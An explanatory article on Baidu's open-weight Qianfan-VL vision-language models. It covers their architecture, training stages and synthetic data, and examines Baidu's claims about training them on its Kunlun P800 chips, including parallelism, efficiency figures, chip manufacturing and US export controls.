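# Baidu's Qianfan-VL: open vision-language models trained on Kunlun chips

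## What Baidu released and how the models were built

Qianfan-VL is a family of three vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. The Qianfan team at the cloud-computing division of Baidu, the Chinese search company, released them in September 2025 with open weights, so anyone can download the models' learned parameters and run them. Baidu built the models for business customers that need to process documents. A customer can use them to extract the line items from an invoice, convert a photographed table into HTML, or check a page of school mathematics. Much of this work relies on optical character recognition (OCR), which turns text in an image into machine-readable text.

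Baidu trained all three models on its own Kunlun P800 chips while US export controls restricted the sale of advanced chips to China. Observers therefore saw these document-reading models as a sign of how well China could manage without American hardware.

### Dates and sizes

Baidu dates version 1.0 to 22 September 2025 in the news list of its *Qianfan-VL Series*, a later version of the project's front page, though accounts of the release often place it in August. The technical report, *Qianfan-VL* by Dong, Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2025), also came out in September. By 24 September, a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Hugging Face's *Qianfan-VL* (2025), had linked to both the report and the weights and called the work a milestone for domestic chips.

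The August date may come from Baidu's cloud conference on the 28th of that month. Shen Dou, who runs the cloud business and is listed in the technical report as a sponsor of the project, launched version 4.0 of the Qianfan platform there. Baidu rents out AI models on this platform. Deep News' *Baidu Intelligence Cloud Launches Qianfan 4.0 with 43% RFT Training Efficiency Improvement* (2025) said the platform offered over 150 models, and mentioned a video generator and more than ten industry models, but not Qianfan-VL. Customers could have had access through the cloud some weeks before the weights came out, but this is conjecture. September is the correct month for the public release.

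The 3B, 8B and 70B models are named for their approximate parameter counts in billions. Baidu recommends the 3B model for reading text in real time on edge devices, which process data locally rather than in a data centre. The 8B model is for ordinary servers and for customers who want to train it further on their own documents. The 70B model is for harder reasoning and for generating training data offline, when no user is waiting for a response. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the models' computing requirements restrict their use on phones and edge hardware, which is in some tension with Baidu's recommendation for the 3B model.

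All three models have a context window of about 32,000 tokens, the units in which a model processes text and images. The question, images and answer must all fit within that window. This is limiting for long documents, as Baidu also acknowledges in the technical report, and how limiting depends on how many tokens each page uses.

### The three parts and where they came from

In each model, a vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers. An adapter converts those lists into a form the language model can use. The language model then processes them together with the user's text and generates the answer.

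Other developers had already trained two of these parts, the encoder and the language model. The encoder is InternViT, from the Chinese InternVL project, and has 300 million parameters in all three models. The language model is Qwen2.5-3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, in the 3B version and Llama 3.1, from the US company Meta, in the 8B and 70B versions. Dong and colleagues report that they tried several combinations before choosing these, and that Llama did better on general image tasks while Qwen was more efficient for small devices. Training started from the original developers' published weights, except for the adapter, which started from random values.

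The adapter is a small network with two layers of matrix multiplication and a simple nonlinear function between them. In the 70B model, it takes in 4,096 numbers at a time and outputs 8,192. If its middle layer is as wide as its output, it has about 100 million weights, or around 0.14% of the 72 billion parameters in the published files.

A small part of the models besides the adapter must also have been new. As part of adapting the Llama-based models to Chinese, Baidu enlarged their vocabulary from about 128,000 entries in Llama 3.1 to 182,025. In the 70B model, each added entry needs a row of 8,192 numbers at the input and another at the output, which adds nearly 0.9 billion parameters that are not in Meta's files. Dong and colleagues do not explain how they set the initial values of these rows. About 98 or 99% of the 70B model still began as weights that others had trained.

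### One image, step by step

The encoder works on squares of 448 by 448 pixels, so the loading code in Baidu's *Qianfan-VL* repository on GitHub first cuts the image into tiles of that size, which preserves small print. The code lists every grid of up to 12 tiles, picks the one whose proportions are closest to the image's, and stretches the image to fit before slicing it. If there is more than one tile, the code also adds a copy of the whole image, shrunk to 448 by 448, to preserve the layout.

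The encoder then divides each tile into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, 32 along each side, or 1,024 in all. The language model receives only 256 tokens per tile, a quarter as many. The adapter's input width suggests how this happens: it is 4,096, exactly four times the encoder's 1,024 numbers per patch, which fits a design that bundles four neighbouring patches into one token. An image cut into *n* tiles, where *n* is more than one, therefore costs

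256 × (*n* + 1) tokens,

and at the limit of 12 tiles that makes 256 × 13 = 3,328. An image that fits in a single tile needs no overview and costs 256. Baidu gives the same formula for InternVL models in the documentation of its cloud service, Baidu's *视觉理解* ("Visual understanding").

The grid rule can give similar paper sizes very different resolutions. A US Letter page is closest in shape to a 3-by-4 grid, so it gets all 12 tiles and uses 3,328 tokens. An A4 page is slightly narrower and just closer to a 2-by-3 grid, so it gets six tiles and uses 1,792 tokens. The A4 page therefore reaches the model at 896 by 1,344 pixels, half the pixels of the Letter page, whatever resolution it was scanned at. Nine Letter pages alone fill about nine tenths of the context window.

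Baidu says the encoder supports images up to 4K resolution, but the published code shrinks 4K images before the model processes them. It resizes a frame of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels to fit a grid of 4 by 2 tiles, or 1,792 by 896 pixels, which is about a fifth of the original pixel count.

### Four stages of training

Because the main parts came already trained, Baidu's work was mostly continued pretraining, which is further large-scale training of a pretrained model. Dong and colleagues divide this work into four stages.

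| Stage | What the training changed | Tokens | Main material |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cross-modal alignment | Adapter only | 100 billion | Image captions, simple questions about images |
| 2. General knowledge injection | All parts | 2.66 trillion | OCR and related tasks 43.8%, captions 41.1%, video 10.7% |
| 3. Domain enhancement | All parts | 0.32 trillion | Document understanding 27.4%, OCR 24.3%, captions 17.6%, mathematics 11.6% |
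| 4. Instruction tuning | All parts | 1 billion | Multi-step instructions, question answering, reasoning |

The adapter starts with random weights, so at first it passes noise to the language model. If all the parts were trained together from the start, the already trained encoder and language model would begin adjusting to that noise. In the first stage, Baidu therefore trained only the adapter, keeping the other two parts frozen until it had learned to convert the encoder's output into something the language model could use. When the team skipped this stage, the training loss (the measure of the model's errors) became unstable early in stage 2, and the finished model was worse.

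Stage 2 used about 86% of the training tokens, and more of it involved reading text than its name suggests. OCR and related tasks, such as extracting named fields from a form, made up about 1.17 trillion tokens. Stage 3, which Baidu presents as the specialist stage, had about 165 billion tokens of OCR and document understanding combined. It differed from stage 2 in the quality and mix of its data. Baidu drew 70% of the data from selected business domains and 30% from general material, which was included to preserve what the model had already learned. The training also moved from easy OCR tasks to problems with several steps.

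Video makes up 10.7% of the stage 2 data, or around 285 billion tokens, which is nearly as many as in all of stage 3. Yet Dong and colleagues list video understanding among the abilities the models lack.

The last stage trained the models to follow instructions. Its data included about 200,000 complex requests. The team made these from five manually written prompts per scenario by adding conditions, quantity limits and required orderings. Other vision-language models generated the responses, which were checked by voting among several models. Finally, Baidu merged the best versions from different training runs into one.

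Baidu's documents give different token counts for stages 2 and 3. The model card (the description accompanying the files on Hugging Face) for Baidu's *Qianfan-VL-8B* lists 3.5 trillion tokens for stage 2 and 300 billion for stage 3, as does the card for the 70B model. The technical report and the undated technical blog, Baidu's *Qianfan-VL*, give 2.66 trillion and 320 billion. The lower figure for stage 2 seems more likely to be correct, because it brings the total for the four stages to 3.08 trillion, and Baidu puts the whole training corpus at 3 trillion in both the report and the repository. The model card's figures would bring the total to 3.9 trillion.

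A second ambiguity matters more for estimating how much computing the training took. Dong and colleagues also write that they trained the language model on 3 trillion tokens of multilingual data, but they don't explain how this relates to the four stages. It seems more likely that this is the same corpus described twice, because the totals match. However, the data breakdown for stage 2 has no category for plain text, which a multilingual corpus would normally contain. Baidu does mention in the blog that stage 2 included enough text to prevent forgetting. If there was a separate run on 3 trillion tokens of text before stage 1, the training was about twice as large as the stages imply.

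### Training data made to order

Business documents are hard to collect in bulk because they are often confidential and someone has to write down the correct reading of each one before a model can learn from it. Baidu generated much of the data it needed, using six pipelines for documents, mathematics problems, charts, tables, formulas and text in natural scenes.

The pipeline for tables is the clearest example of the method. A program first creates an empty table with a random number of rows and columns, between 3 and 20 of each. It fills the cells using Faker, a software library that generates plausible names, dates and amounts, or using a language model where the contents need to make sense together. It merges some cells at random, because most table-reading programs make mistakes on merged cells. Then it renders the table as an image in one of more than 50 visual styles modelled on financial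 statements, statistical reports and technical documents. Finally, it skews the image, shifts the colours and adds blur to imitate a bad scan or a photograph taken at an angle.

The HTML code that produced each table image is also the transcription that the model should return, so no human has to label anything and the label cannot be wrong. The synthetic tables are less realistic, however, because fifty-odd styles are a small sample of the ways companies lay out tables. Baidu also mixed in existing datasets.

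The pipeline for text in natural scenes starts from photographs and uses a small OCR model to discard any that already contain writing, since that writing would be unlabelled. Other models estimate the depth of the scene and find flat surfaces such as walls and shopfronts. The pipeline then projects text in one of over a dozen languages onto a surface in correct perspective and blends it in to match the lighting.

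Baidu had a weaker guarantee of correct answers for charts. It took the charts from open datasets and image search, so it usually lacked the underlying data to use as the answer. Instead, a vision-language model summarized each chart, and the pipeline generated questions from the summary, then answers from the questions and the summary. If the model misread a bar, the error would carry into both the question and the answer, and the two would still agree. Dong and colleagues used a reasoning model and human reviewers to catch such errors, but they report no error rate.

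### Chain of thought

The 8B and 70B models can also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To teach them this, Baidu assembled about 200,000 mathematics problems and had stronger models write long solutions. Dong and colleagues name only one of these stronger models, DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 reads only text, which is probably why Baidu started with written problems and then turned many of them into images.

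For each problem, the team generated five to ten solutions and kept the one a separate scoring model rated highest. The team also checked the intermediate steps, because a solution can reach the right number through two errors that cancel out. Human experts reviewed a tenth of the samples.

The user decides when the model reasons. Baidu added two special markers to the vocabulary for the start and end of reasoning. If the prompt includes the opening marker, the model works through the problem before answering, and the user sees only the answer. Otherwise, the model replies directly. Reasoning takes time and tokens, and a customer who wants the total off a receipt doesn't need it.

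A long chain of reasoning can still be wrong. In one of the demonstrations Baidu chose for its blog, the model uses a chart of popular gifts to pick a Valentine's present for a man. After several paragraphs of reasoning, it picks a phone, wrongly stating that the phone's popularity score of 44.36 is higher than perfume's 47.62.

### Licence

Baidu's repository lists the project under the MIT License, which permits almost any use, including commercial use, as long as the copyright notice is kept. The model cards are less clear. The licence line on the 70B model's card, Baidu's *Qianfan-VL* on Hugging Face, is an unfilled placeholder, and a copy of Baidu's *Qianfan-VL-8B* card on the hosting service Friendli lists the licence as "other".

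Meta's terms for Llama 3.1 are stricter than MIT's. Under the Llama 3.1 Community License, anyone who distributes a model built from Llama must include a copy of the agreement, display "Built with Llama" and begin the model's name with "Llama". Users must also follow Meta's acceptable-use policy, and companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission from Meta. The names Qianfan-VL-8B and Qianfan-VL-70B do not follow the naming rule, though Baidu credits Llama 3.1 on the model cards and in the technical report. This does not prove a breach, because the MIT notice may cover only the code in the repository and Baidu may have its own arrangement with Meta. A company planning to build a product on the 8B or 70B model still has reason to read Meta's licence as well as Baidu's.

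## Baidu's case: its own chips can train competitive models

Baidu presents Qianfan-VL as proof that its in-house chips are ready for large-scale training. In the *Qianfan-VL* technical report, Dong and colleagues write that they trained all three models entirely on Kunlun P800 chips, that a single job ran on more than 5,000 of them, and that scaling efficiency stayed above 90%.

Training a model is a much harder test of a chip than running a finished one. A 70B model can answer questions on a handful of chips, and if one fails, the user can resend the question. Training links thousands of chips for long periods, and one faulty chip can stop them all. Baidu's engineers also had to get Llama, Qwen and InternViT running on the P800, although other developers had built those three networks without that chip in mind. The engineers used P800s for their trials of different combinations as well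 as for the final runs. A Chinese company that wants to train a model and can't buy Nvidia's best chips therefore has a reason to consider renting P800s from Baidu.

### Kunlunxin and the P800

The P800 is Kunlunxin's third-generation AI chip. Kunlunxin started as a chip team inside Baidu and became a separate company in 2021. Baidu still controls it with a 57.67% stake, according to TrendForce's *Baidu Chip Unit Kunlunxin Reportedly Launches STAR Market IPO Process* (2026).

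The P800's peak speed is 345 TFLOPS (trillion operations per second) on the 16-bit numbers (FP16) common in AI training. The semiconductor research firm TechInsights compares it with Nvidia's A100 and Huawei's Ascend 910B. Nvidia lists the A100, launched in 2020, at 312 TFLOPS and the H100, launched in 2022, at about 990. On paper, a P800 is slightly faster than an A100 and about a third as fast as an H100. Baidu's case doesn't depend on matching Nvidia chip for chip, because a company can make up for slower chips by buying more of them if they work well together, though it then spends more money and uses more electricity.

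### Splitting one model across thousands of chips

A P800 has 96 GB of memory, according to Baidu's quick-start guide to training its ERNIE 4.5 language model on Kunlun hardware. The 70B version of Qianfan-VL has 72 billion parameters. In a standard training setup, each parameter takes up about 16 bytes, which hold its value, the latest correction to it, and the running averages that the training algorithm keeps. The total is about 1,150 GB, which would fill the memory of 12 chips before counting any intermediate results. The engineers therefore have to split the model across chips, as well as the data. Dong and colleagues combined three ways of doing this.

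**Tensor parallelism** splits each layer's matrices across a group of chips. Each chip computes part of the result, and the chips then exchange their parts. These exchanges happen many times for each batch of data, so Baidu kept each group inside one machine, where connections are fastest. Baidu's guide describes machines with eight P800s.

**Pipeline parallelism** splits the model by depth. The 70B model's language part has 80 layers, so one group of machines might hold the first 20, the next group the following 20, and so on. Each group passes its output to the next. The drawback is that the last group has nothing to do until the first results arrive, and the first group runs out of work before the last has finished. Engineers call this idle time the bubble. They shrink it by cutting each batch into small pieces and feeding them through one after another. With *p* groups and *m* pieces,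 the idle share in a simple schedule is

(*p* − 1) / (*m* + *p* − 1).

With four groups, it takes more than 57 pieces to get below 5%, the level Baidu reports. Baidu's schedule also alternates forward passes, which compute an answer, with backward passes, which compute the corrections. This saves memory by letting each group discard intermediate results sooner.

**Data parallelism** copies the whole arrangement. Baidu does not publish its actual split, but as an illustration, if each layer were split across eight chips and the layers were divided into four groups, one copy of the model would occupy 32 chips, and 5,000 chips would hold 156 copies. Each copy processes different examples, and all the copies must average their corrections before the next step. For the 70B model, these corrections come to about 144 GB per copy at 16 bits per parameter. Baidu reports that it cut the communication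 for this averaging by 60%, but does not explain how.

To handle long inputs and uneven workloads, Baidu also split long sequences between chips, adjusted the batch size to the length of the inputs, and distributed the layers according to how much computing each needed. It says splitting the sequences halved memory use at the full context length of 32,000 tokens. To save more memory, the system discarded some intermediate results and recomputed them when needed.

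### Moving data while multiplying

All three methods need constant communication, and chips sit idle while they wait for data. Baidu's main hardware argument is that the P800 has separate units for communication and matrix multiplication, so transferring data doesn't take computing power from multiplication. Dong and colleagues write that the two compete for the same resources on a conventional GPU.

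The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) provides independent support for this. It describes how DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each Nvidia H800 to handle communication, and it recommends that chipmakers move that work to dedicated hardware. Nvidia users can also overlap communication and computation, but they may give up some of the chip's processing units to do it.

Baidu's example is a pair of operations that occurs throughout tensor parallelism. In the first, AllGather, each chip collects the pieces of data held by the others in its group. It then multiplies the assembled data by its slice of a matrix. Baidu's software cuts the data into blocks and sends them through a separate queue, so the chip multiplies the first block while the second is arriving, instead of waiting for all the data.

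Suppose collecting takes 4 milliseconds and multiplying takes 6. Done one after the other, they take 10 milliseconds. With eight blocks, the chip waits half a millisecond for the first block, then multiplies for 6 while the rest arrive, for a total of 6.5. With smaller blocks, the total approaches 6 milliseconds, or 40% less time.

Baidu reports the same 40% saving for large operations. Overlapping two tasks can't save more time than the shorter one takes, so if overlap explains the whole gain, the chips must have spent between 40% and 60% of the original time moving data, about as long as they spent multiplying it. The 40% saving does not apply to training as a whole, which includes a lot of other work.

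### What 90% scaling efficiency means

Scaling efficiency is the speed of a large cluster divided by the speed it would have if every added chip contributed in full. At 90%, a cluster of 5,000 chips trains as fast as 4,500 chips would if they lost no time to coordination. This is a good result if Baidu measured it against a small cluster, because chips usually spend a larger share of their time communicating and waiting as a cluster grows.

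But scaling efficiency doesn't measure how fast each chip trains. Two clusters of 5,000 P800s could both have 90% scaling efficiency, but if the chips in one ran at 40% of their peak speed and those in the other at 20%, the first would finish the same training run in half the time. Slower chips can even raise scaling efficiency, because communication has more time to finish while they compute.

Dong and colleagues do not report utilization, the share of the chips' peak arithmetic capacity that goes into training the model. That figure would settle this. The omission is strange because Baidu reported 47% utilization for the largest model in its *ERNIE 4.5 Technical Report*, which it published less than three months before Qianfan-VL.

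Baidu also doesn't state the size of its baseline cluster. If it compared 5,000 chips with 1,000, the 90% figure doesn't include any efficiency already lost in scaling to 1,000. If those 1,000 ran at 85% of the ideal speed relative to a single machine, the full cluster would run at 76.5%.

Dong and colleagues also don't report how long the training took, how often it broke down, or which of the three models used the 5,000 chips. Breakdowns matter at this scale even with mature hardware. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training the largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100s. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 5,000 would stop two to three times a day. Baidu published no comparison run on Nvidia chips, so a customer can't work out how many P800s it takes to replace one A100.

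None of this is a reason to doubt that the training took place on P800s. The evidence shows that thousands of the chips could complete a long job together, but not that they did so quickly or cheaply.

### Larger clusters and ERNIE 5.1

A single success may depend heavily on months of special attention from engineers, so it matters whether Baidu has repeated it. Baidu had the hardware for larger runs before the release, having announced a cluster of about 30,000 P800s in April 2025. BestHub's *Deploying GLM-5 on Baidu Kunlun P800 XPU with vLLM‑Kunlun Plugin* gives the figure as 32,000 and describes the cluster as an expansion of a 10,000-chip cluster from February. Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, said at the time that the larger cluster could train several models with hundreds of billions of parameters at once, but he was describing its capacity rather than a model Baidu had trained.

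In August 2026, Baidu said that Kunlunxin had delivered several P800 clusters in the 10,000-chip class to customers since 2025, and that its chips were in use in finance, energy, manufacturing and internet companies. Deliveries ranged from a few dozen chips to tens of thousands. This shows demand, but Baidu did not say how many of these customers train large models and how many only run them. Running models on the chips is common, since BestHub lists DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM among those that Baidu's cloud division has deployed on them.

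The best evidence that Baidu has again trained a model on its own chips is a claim about ERNIE 5.1, a version of its main language model released in May 2026. Shen Dou, the head of Baidu's cloud business, said at the company's Create 2026 developer conference that an all-domestic Kunlun cluster had completed the training of an "important version" of ERNIE 5.1, according to Coinlive, which cited the Chinese financial news service Jin10. Shen gave an effective training rate of 97% and said that clusters of 10,000 chips scaled at over 85%.

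These numbers supply something the Qianfan-VL report leaves out. The effective training rate is normally the share of time a cluster spends making progress rather than stopped or recovering from a fault. At 97%, a month-long run would lose about 22 hours. Meta reported more than 90% for its largest Llama 3.1 model, on a bigger cluster and perhaps with a different definition. The scaling figure looks reasonable too. If 5,000 chips do the work of 4,500 and 10,000 do the work of 8,500, the second 5,000 add 4,000 chips' worth of speed, or 80% of the ideal. Shen again gave no utilization figure.

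ERNIE 5.1 also seems to have been a competitive model. *Baidu's Ernie 5.1 cuts 94 percent of pre-training costs*, an article in The Decoder, reports that a preview version ranked 13th on Text Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. It scored 1,476 points, against 1,503 for the leader, a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 27-point gap means the lower-ranked model would win about 46% of direct comparisons.

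It is hard to tell how much of that strength came from Kunlun chips, because Baidu extracted ERNIE 5.1 from a larger model, ERNIE 5.0, instead of pretraining it from scratch. *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026), by Baidu's ERNIE Team, describes a single pretraining run that produced a family of smaller models inside the large one, with different depths and numbers of specialized subnetworks. Baidu developed one of these into ERNIE 5.1, which is how it could put the pretraining cost at only 6% of the cost of similar models, as reported in CnTechPost's *Baidu releases Ernie 5.1 with pre-training cost at only 6%* (2026). Most of the expensive training had already been done for ERNIE 5.0, and Shen's reported claim covers only ERNIE 5.1.

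The phrase "important version" is also vague, since it could refer to the model Baidu released or to an intermediate one. If it was the released model, ERNIE 5.1 is a stronger result than Qianfan-VL, which started from other companies' weights. Either way, ERNIE 5.1 is a second reported training success on Kunlun chips, probably on a larger cluster.

### Other models trained on Chinese chips

Other Chinese companies have also trained large models without Nvidia chips. Huawei trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a language model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 of its own Ascend chips. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports a utilization of 30%, while Baidu's account gives no utilization figure. In January 2026, the Beijing company Zhipu released GLM-Image, an open-weight image generator trained entirely on Huawei hardware. Zhipu called it the first state-of-the-art multimodal model to complete its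 whole training on Chinese chips, although Baidu had made much the same claim for Qianfan-VL four months earlier.

The best-known failure also involved Huawei's chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train the successor to its R1 model on Ascend chips. DeepSeek could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips for training while using Ascend to run the model. The newspaper's sources blamed unstable hardware, slow connections between chips and weak software. Baidu says it solved these problems on the P800, which makes its achievement look more impressive. However, failed runs tend to become public only through leaks, because companies publicize the ones that work.

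Competition has moved to larger systems. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) described a 100,000-chip cluster from the Chinese manufacturer Sugon, shown in Shanghai in July 2026, and a new Huawei "supernode". A supernode links many chips closely enough to work like one machine. Baidu has its own, with 256 chips. Supernodes are attractive for training because tensor parallelism can extend beyond the eight chips in one box.

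### What Baidu stands to gain

Nearly all the evidence for the P800's training performance comes from Baidu, which has a large financial interest in the chip. Baidu rents out Kunlun chips through its cloud and sells them through Kunlunxin. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue from AI cloud infrastructure rose 94% to 8.2 billion yuan, according to 东方财富网's *百度第三季度GPU云收入增长191%，昆仑芯M100预计年底前具备量产条件* (2026). That was about a third of Baidu's revenue outside its video service iQiyi, while its advertising business was weak.

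Baidu is also preparing to list Kunlunxin on the stock market. The chip company filed confidentially in Hong Kong on 1 January 2026, as Caixin's *Baidu’s Chip Unit Kunlunxin Files for Hong Kong IPO* (2026) reported, and in May it began the process for a second listing in Shanghai. Press reports then put its likely value near HK$100 billion (about US$13 billion). By late June, the reported target was US$50 billion, according to the US publication The Information, cited in The Straits Times' *Baidu’s AI chip unit Kunlunxin targets $64.6 billion Hong Kong IPO* (2026). The figure in that headline is in Singapore dollars.

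The same report said that Kunlunxin had asked investors to buy chips worth three to seven times the shares they planned to buy. Reuters could not immediately verify this. If it is true, some demand for Kunlun chips comes from investors who want the shares, so sales figures are weaker evidence of the chips' quality.

Kunlunxin had not listed by mid-November 2026. Li said then that the listing process was continuing and that Kunlunxin would keep improving its chips and raising output, according to 澎湃新闻's *李彦宏：继续推进昆仑芯上市流程，AI原生应用尚处在非常早期的阶段* (2026). Kunlunxin's next chip, the M100, is meant mainly for running finished models rather than training them. Baidu planned to launch it in early 2026 but now expects it to be ready for mass production by the end of the year.

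## The narrower reading: borrowed weights and a chip made partly abroad

Even if all of Baidu's figures are right, its claim that the models were "trained entirely" on Kunlun P800 chips applies only to Baidu's own training, which began after other developers had trained nearly all of the weights. Baidu's chip unit designed the P800, but the South Korean company Samsung seems to have manufactured much of it.

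### How much of the training ran on Kunlun chips

A common rule of thumb estimates the computing work of training as

6 × parameters × tokens.

Training Qianfan-VL's 70B model took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model computes its output and about four more when the training software works out corrections to the parameters. The four training stages used 3.08 trillion tokens in total, which gives about 6 × 70 billion × 3.08 trillion operations. The first stage changed only the adapter and so needed fewer operations per token, but accounting for this lowers the total by only about 1%.

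At an assumed utilization of 40%, 5,000 P800s would finish the run in about 22 days. At the 30% that Huawei reported for Pangu Ultra MoE, they would need 29 days. The 8B model would take two and a half days at 40%.

Meta pretrained Llama 3.1 70B on about 15 trillion tokens, using Nvidia chips. The same formula gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost five times as much as Baidu's run. By this estimate, the P800s did about a sixth of the combined training computation for the 70B model. The proportion is the same for the 8B model, because Meta trained its 8B version on about as many tokens and model size cancels out of the ratio.

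The P800s' share could be higher, because the four stages may not include the 3 trillion tokens of multilingual data that Dong and colleagues mention. If they don't, Baidu's total would double to about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or six weeks of work, and its share would rise to 29%. The share could also be lower, because the estimate leaves out the original training of InternViT and of the models that generated training data. One of those was DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on a model it had trained on Nvidia H800s.

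Dong and colleagues disclose the starting weights in the caption to their architecture diagram. But their abstract, which is all many readers see, includes the claim about Kunlun chips and leaves out Llama, Qwen and InternViT.

In Baidu's defence, training updated every parameter from stage 2 onwards, so each step required the same multiplications, exchanges and averaging from the P800s as pretraining from scratch would. The run was also large by the standards of a few years ago. Baidu's continued pretraining used more compute than Meta's entire pretraining of Llama 2 70B in 2023, which took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP for 2 trillion tokens. Three weeks is also long enough to expose unreliable hardware. At the failure rate Meta reported for its H100s, a cluster of 5,000 chips would have stopped about 50 times in that period.

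That answer works well for the hardware and its software, but less well for the claim that China can build such models without American chips, because Baidu's 70B model started from weights that Meta trained on Nvidia chips. Baidu could have avoided relying on an American company's model by starting from one of Alibaba's larger Qwen models, but those may also have been trained on American chips.

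Baidu could have supplied the computation for Meta's part of the work as well. It had an obvious reason not to, since Meta was giving the weights away. The work would have taken about three and a half months on 5,000 P800s at 40% utilization, or about two and a half weeks on the cluster of 30,000 that Baidu announced in April 2025, if the chips kept up the same rate. But a run from random weights can also fail in ways that continued pretraining avoids, and Qianfan-VL provides no evidence about those failures.

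### Who made the P800

Kunlunxin designs its chips, but other companies make them. A chip factory, or foundry, makes the processor, a small rectangle of silicon called a die. A packaging company then mounts the die beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which can supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy.

Kunlunxin's earlier chips came from foreign foundries. Samsung made and packaged the first generation using its 14-nanometre process, according to TechInsights' *Baidu Kunlun I SoC Digital Floorplan Analysis*. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract chipmaker, made the second-generation die, according to TechInsights' *Baidu Kunlun II A2S1CAXGA SoC Packaging Quick Look Analysis*.

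TechInsights' *Baidu Kunlunxin P800 AI Accelerator Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2026) compares two versions of the P800, one in a Samsung package called I-CubeS4 and the other in a Chinese-made package. Both use an interposer, a thin slab of silicon whose dense wiring connects the processor to the memory. The two versions differ in their interposers, encapsulation and the substrate underneath, but their pins match, so either fits the same circuit board. TechInsights says it is rare for a chip to have two sources for packaging this advanced.

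It is less clear who made the die. The public summary of TechInsights' *Baidu Kunlunxin P800 AI Accelerator Processor Floorplan Analysis* (2026) does not name the foundry. *Samsung's AI chip business now depends on Chinese firms more than ever* (Shaik, 2025) summarizes the best public evidence, an April 2025 Financial Times report. According to that report, Samsung manufactured the P800, which used Samsung's HBM, and sold Kunlunxin more than three years' supply of logic dies, the processor part of an AI chip. Samsung said it "strictly complies" with US export rules and would not comment on customers.

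A stockpile like that could explain the second package. If Samsung stopped packaging the chips while Kunlunxin still held unused dies, Kunlunxin would have needed a Chinese company to package them to fit its existing boards. In that case, the Chinese-packaged P800 would contain a Korean-made processor. But a Chinese foundry could instead have made the dies for that version. Neither Baidu nor TechInsights has publicly said which explanation is right, or whose memory the Chinese package contains.

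Baidu also hasn't said which version it used to train Qianfan-VL, but the dates suggest it was Samsung's. Baidu had a cluster of 10,000 P800s by February 2025, and a packaging company must have finished those chips before or around the time Samsung reportedly stopped supplying them.

Dong and colleagues call the hardware "proprietary", which is accurate because a Baidu subsidiary designed the chip. They also describe the training as a milestone in developing "independent AI capabilities", which is harder to defend. The P800 made Baidu less dependent on Nvidia, but it still relied on at least one foreign manufacturer.

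Like Kunlunxin, Huawei relied on foreign manufacturing. It designed its Ascend 910B and 910C in China, but TSMC made the vast majority of their dies, according to *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. The firm also reports that Huawei got around US sanctions by buying about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo.

### How US export controls reached Kunlunxin

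The US began restricting sales of Nvidia's best AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded by designing slower chips for Chinese customers, including the H20, which has a peak speed of 148 TFLOPS on 16-bit numbers, less than half the P800's 345. The US restricted the H20 too in April 2025, then allowed sales again that summer. For training, the P800 was slower than Nvidia's best chips, which Baidu could not buy, but on paper it was faster than the H20. The H20 is better suited to running finished models, which depends more on memory than on arithmetic.

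Nvidia's loss of access could help Kunlunxin, but US restrictions on manufacturing can stop Kunlunxin from getting its own chips made. The restrictions apply to foreign foundries because they use American equipment. *Further Chip Restrictions on China*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that in November 2024 TSMC told Baidu, Alibaba and other Chinese customers it would stop making their most advanced chips from the 13th of that month. The halt covered designs at 7 nanometres and below. The US Commerce Department had ordered it after a TSMC-made chip was found in a Huawei AI system.

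If Samsung made the P800's die, TSMC's halt did not stop production of the P800, but it closed off the most obvious alternative to Samsung. Farooqui (2024), in *Latest US orders on China bring more pain for Samsung Foundry*, relayed a report that Samsung had also complied with similar US instructions.

On 2 December 2024, the US extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and to more of the equipment for making it, as the Washington think tank CSIS explains in *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. Chinese companies had already stocked up on HBM. Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report* says that, by SemiAnalysis's count, they had bought about 11.4 million stacks from Samsung.

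More Samsung HBM may have reached China after the ban. The Korea Times' *US regulations on China-bound chips to weigh on Samsung Electronics* (2025) describes a suspected route in which Chinese companies buy packaged products containing the HBM and then remove it. It is not known how much of either supply went to Kunlunxin.

Samsung then reportedly stopped packaging Kunlun chips on 22 January 2025. The evidence for this date is thin because Akihabara News' *Samsung Halts Supply of AI Chips to Baidu* gives no source for it. Later reports suggest the partnership was in trouble. Samsung had planned to mass-produce a new AI chip for Baidu in 2025, using its 2-nanometre process and its own HBM, but the talks stalled after Donald Trump took office, according to TrendForce's *Samsung-Baidu 2nm Chip Deal Reportedly Stalls Amid U.S.-China Tensions* (2025), which cites the Korean newspaper Sedaily.

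In July 2025, Samsung forecast a 56% year-on-year fall in quarterly operating profit and blamed US restrictions on AI chips for China (Fortune, 2025). The fall is consistent with a loss of Chinese business, but it was far too large for Kunlunxin's orders to explain. Chen and Wang pointed out in *Samsung vanishes from Baidu's AI chip roadmap amid rising geopolitical tensions* that Baidu did not identify a manufacturer when it presented a five-year chip plan that November.

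### The move to Chinese suppliers

Baidu can argue that its next chips solve the manufacturing problem. Kunlunxin first showed the M100 chip at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026. *百度昆仑芯M100首次展出* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, reports that Kunlunxin built the chip with an entirely Chinese supply chain to compete with Nvidia's H20.

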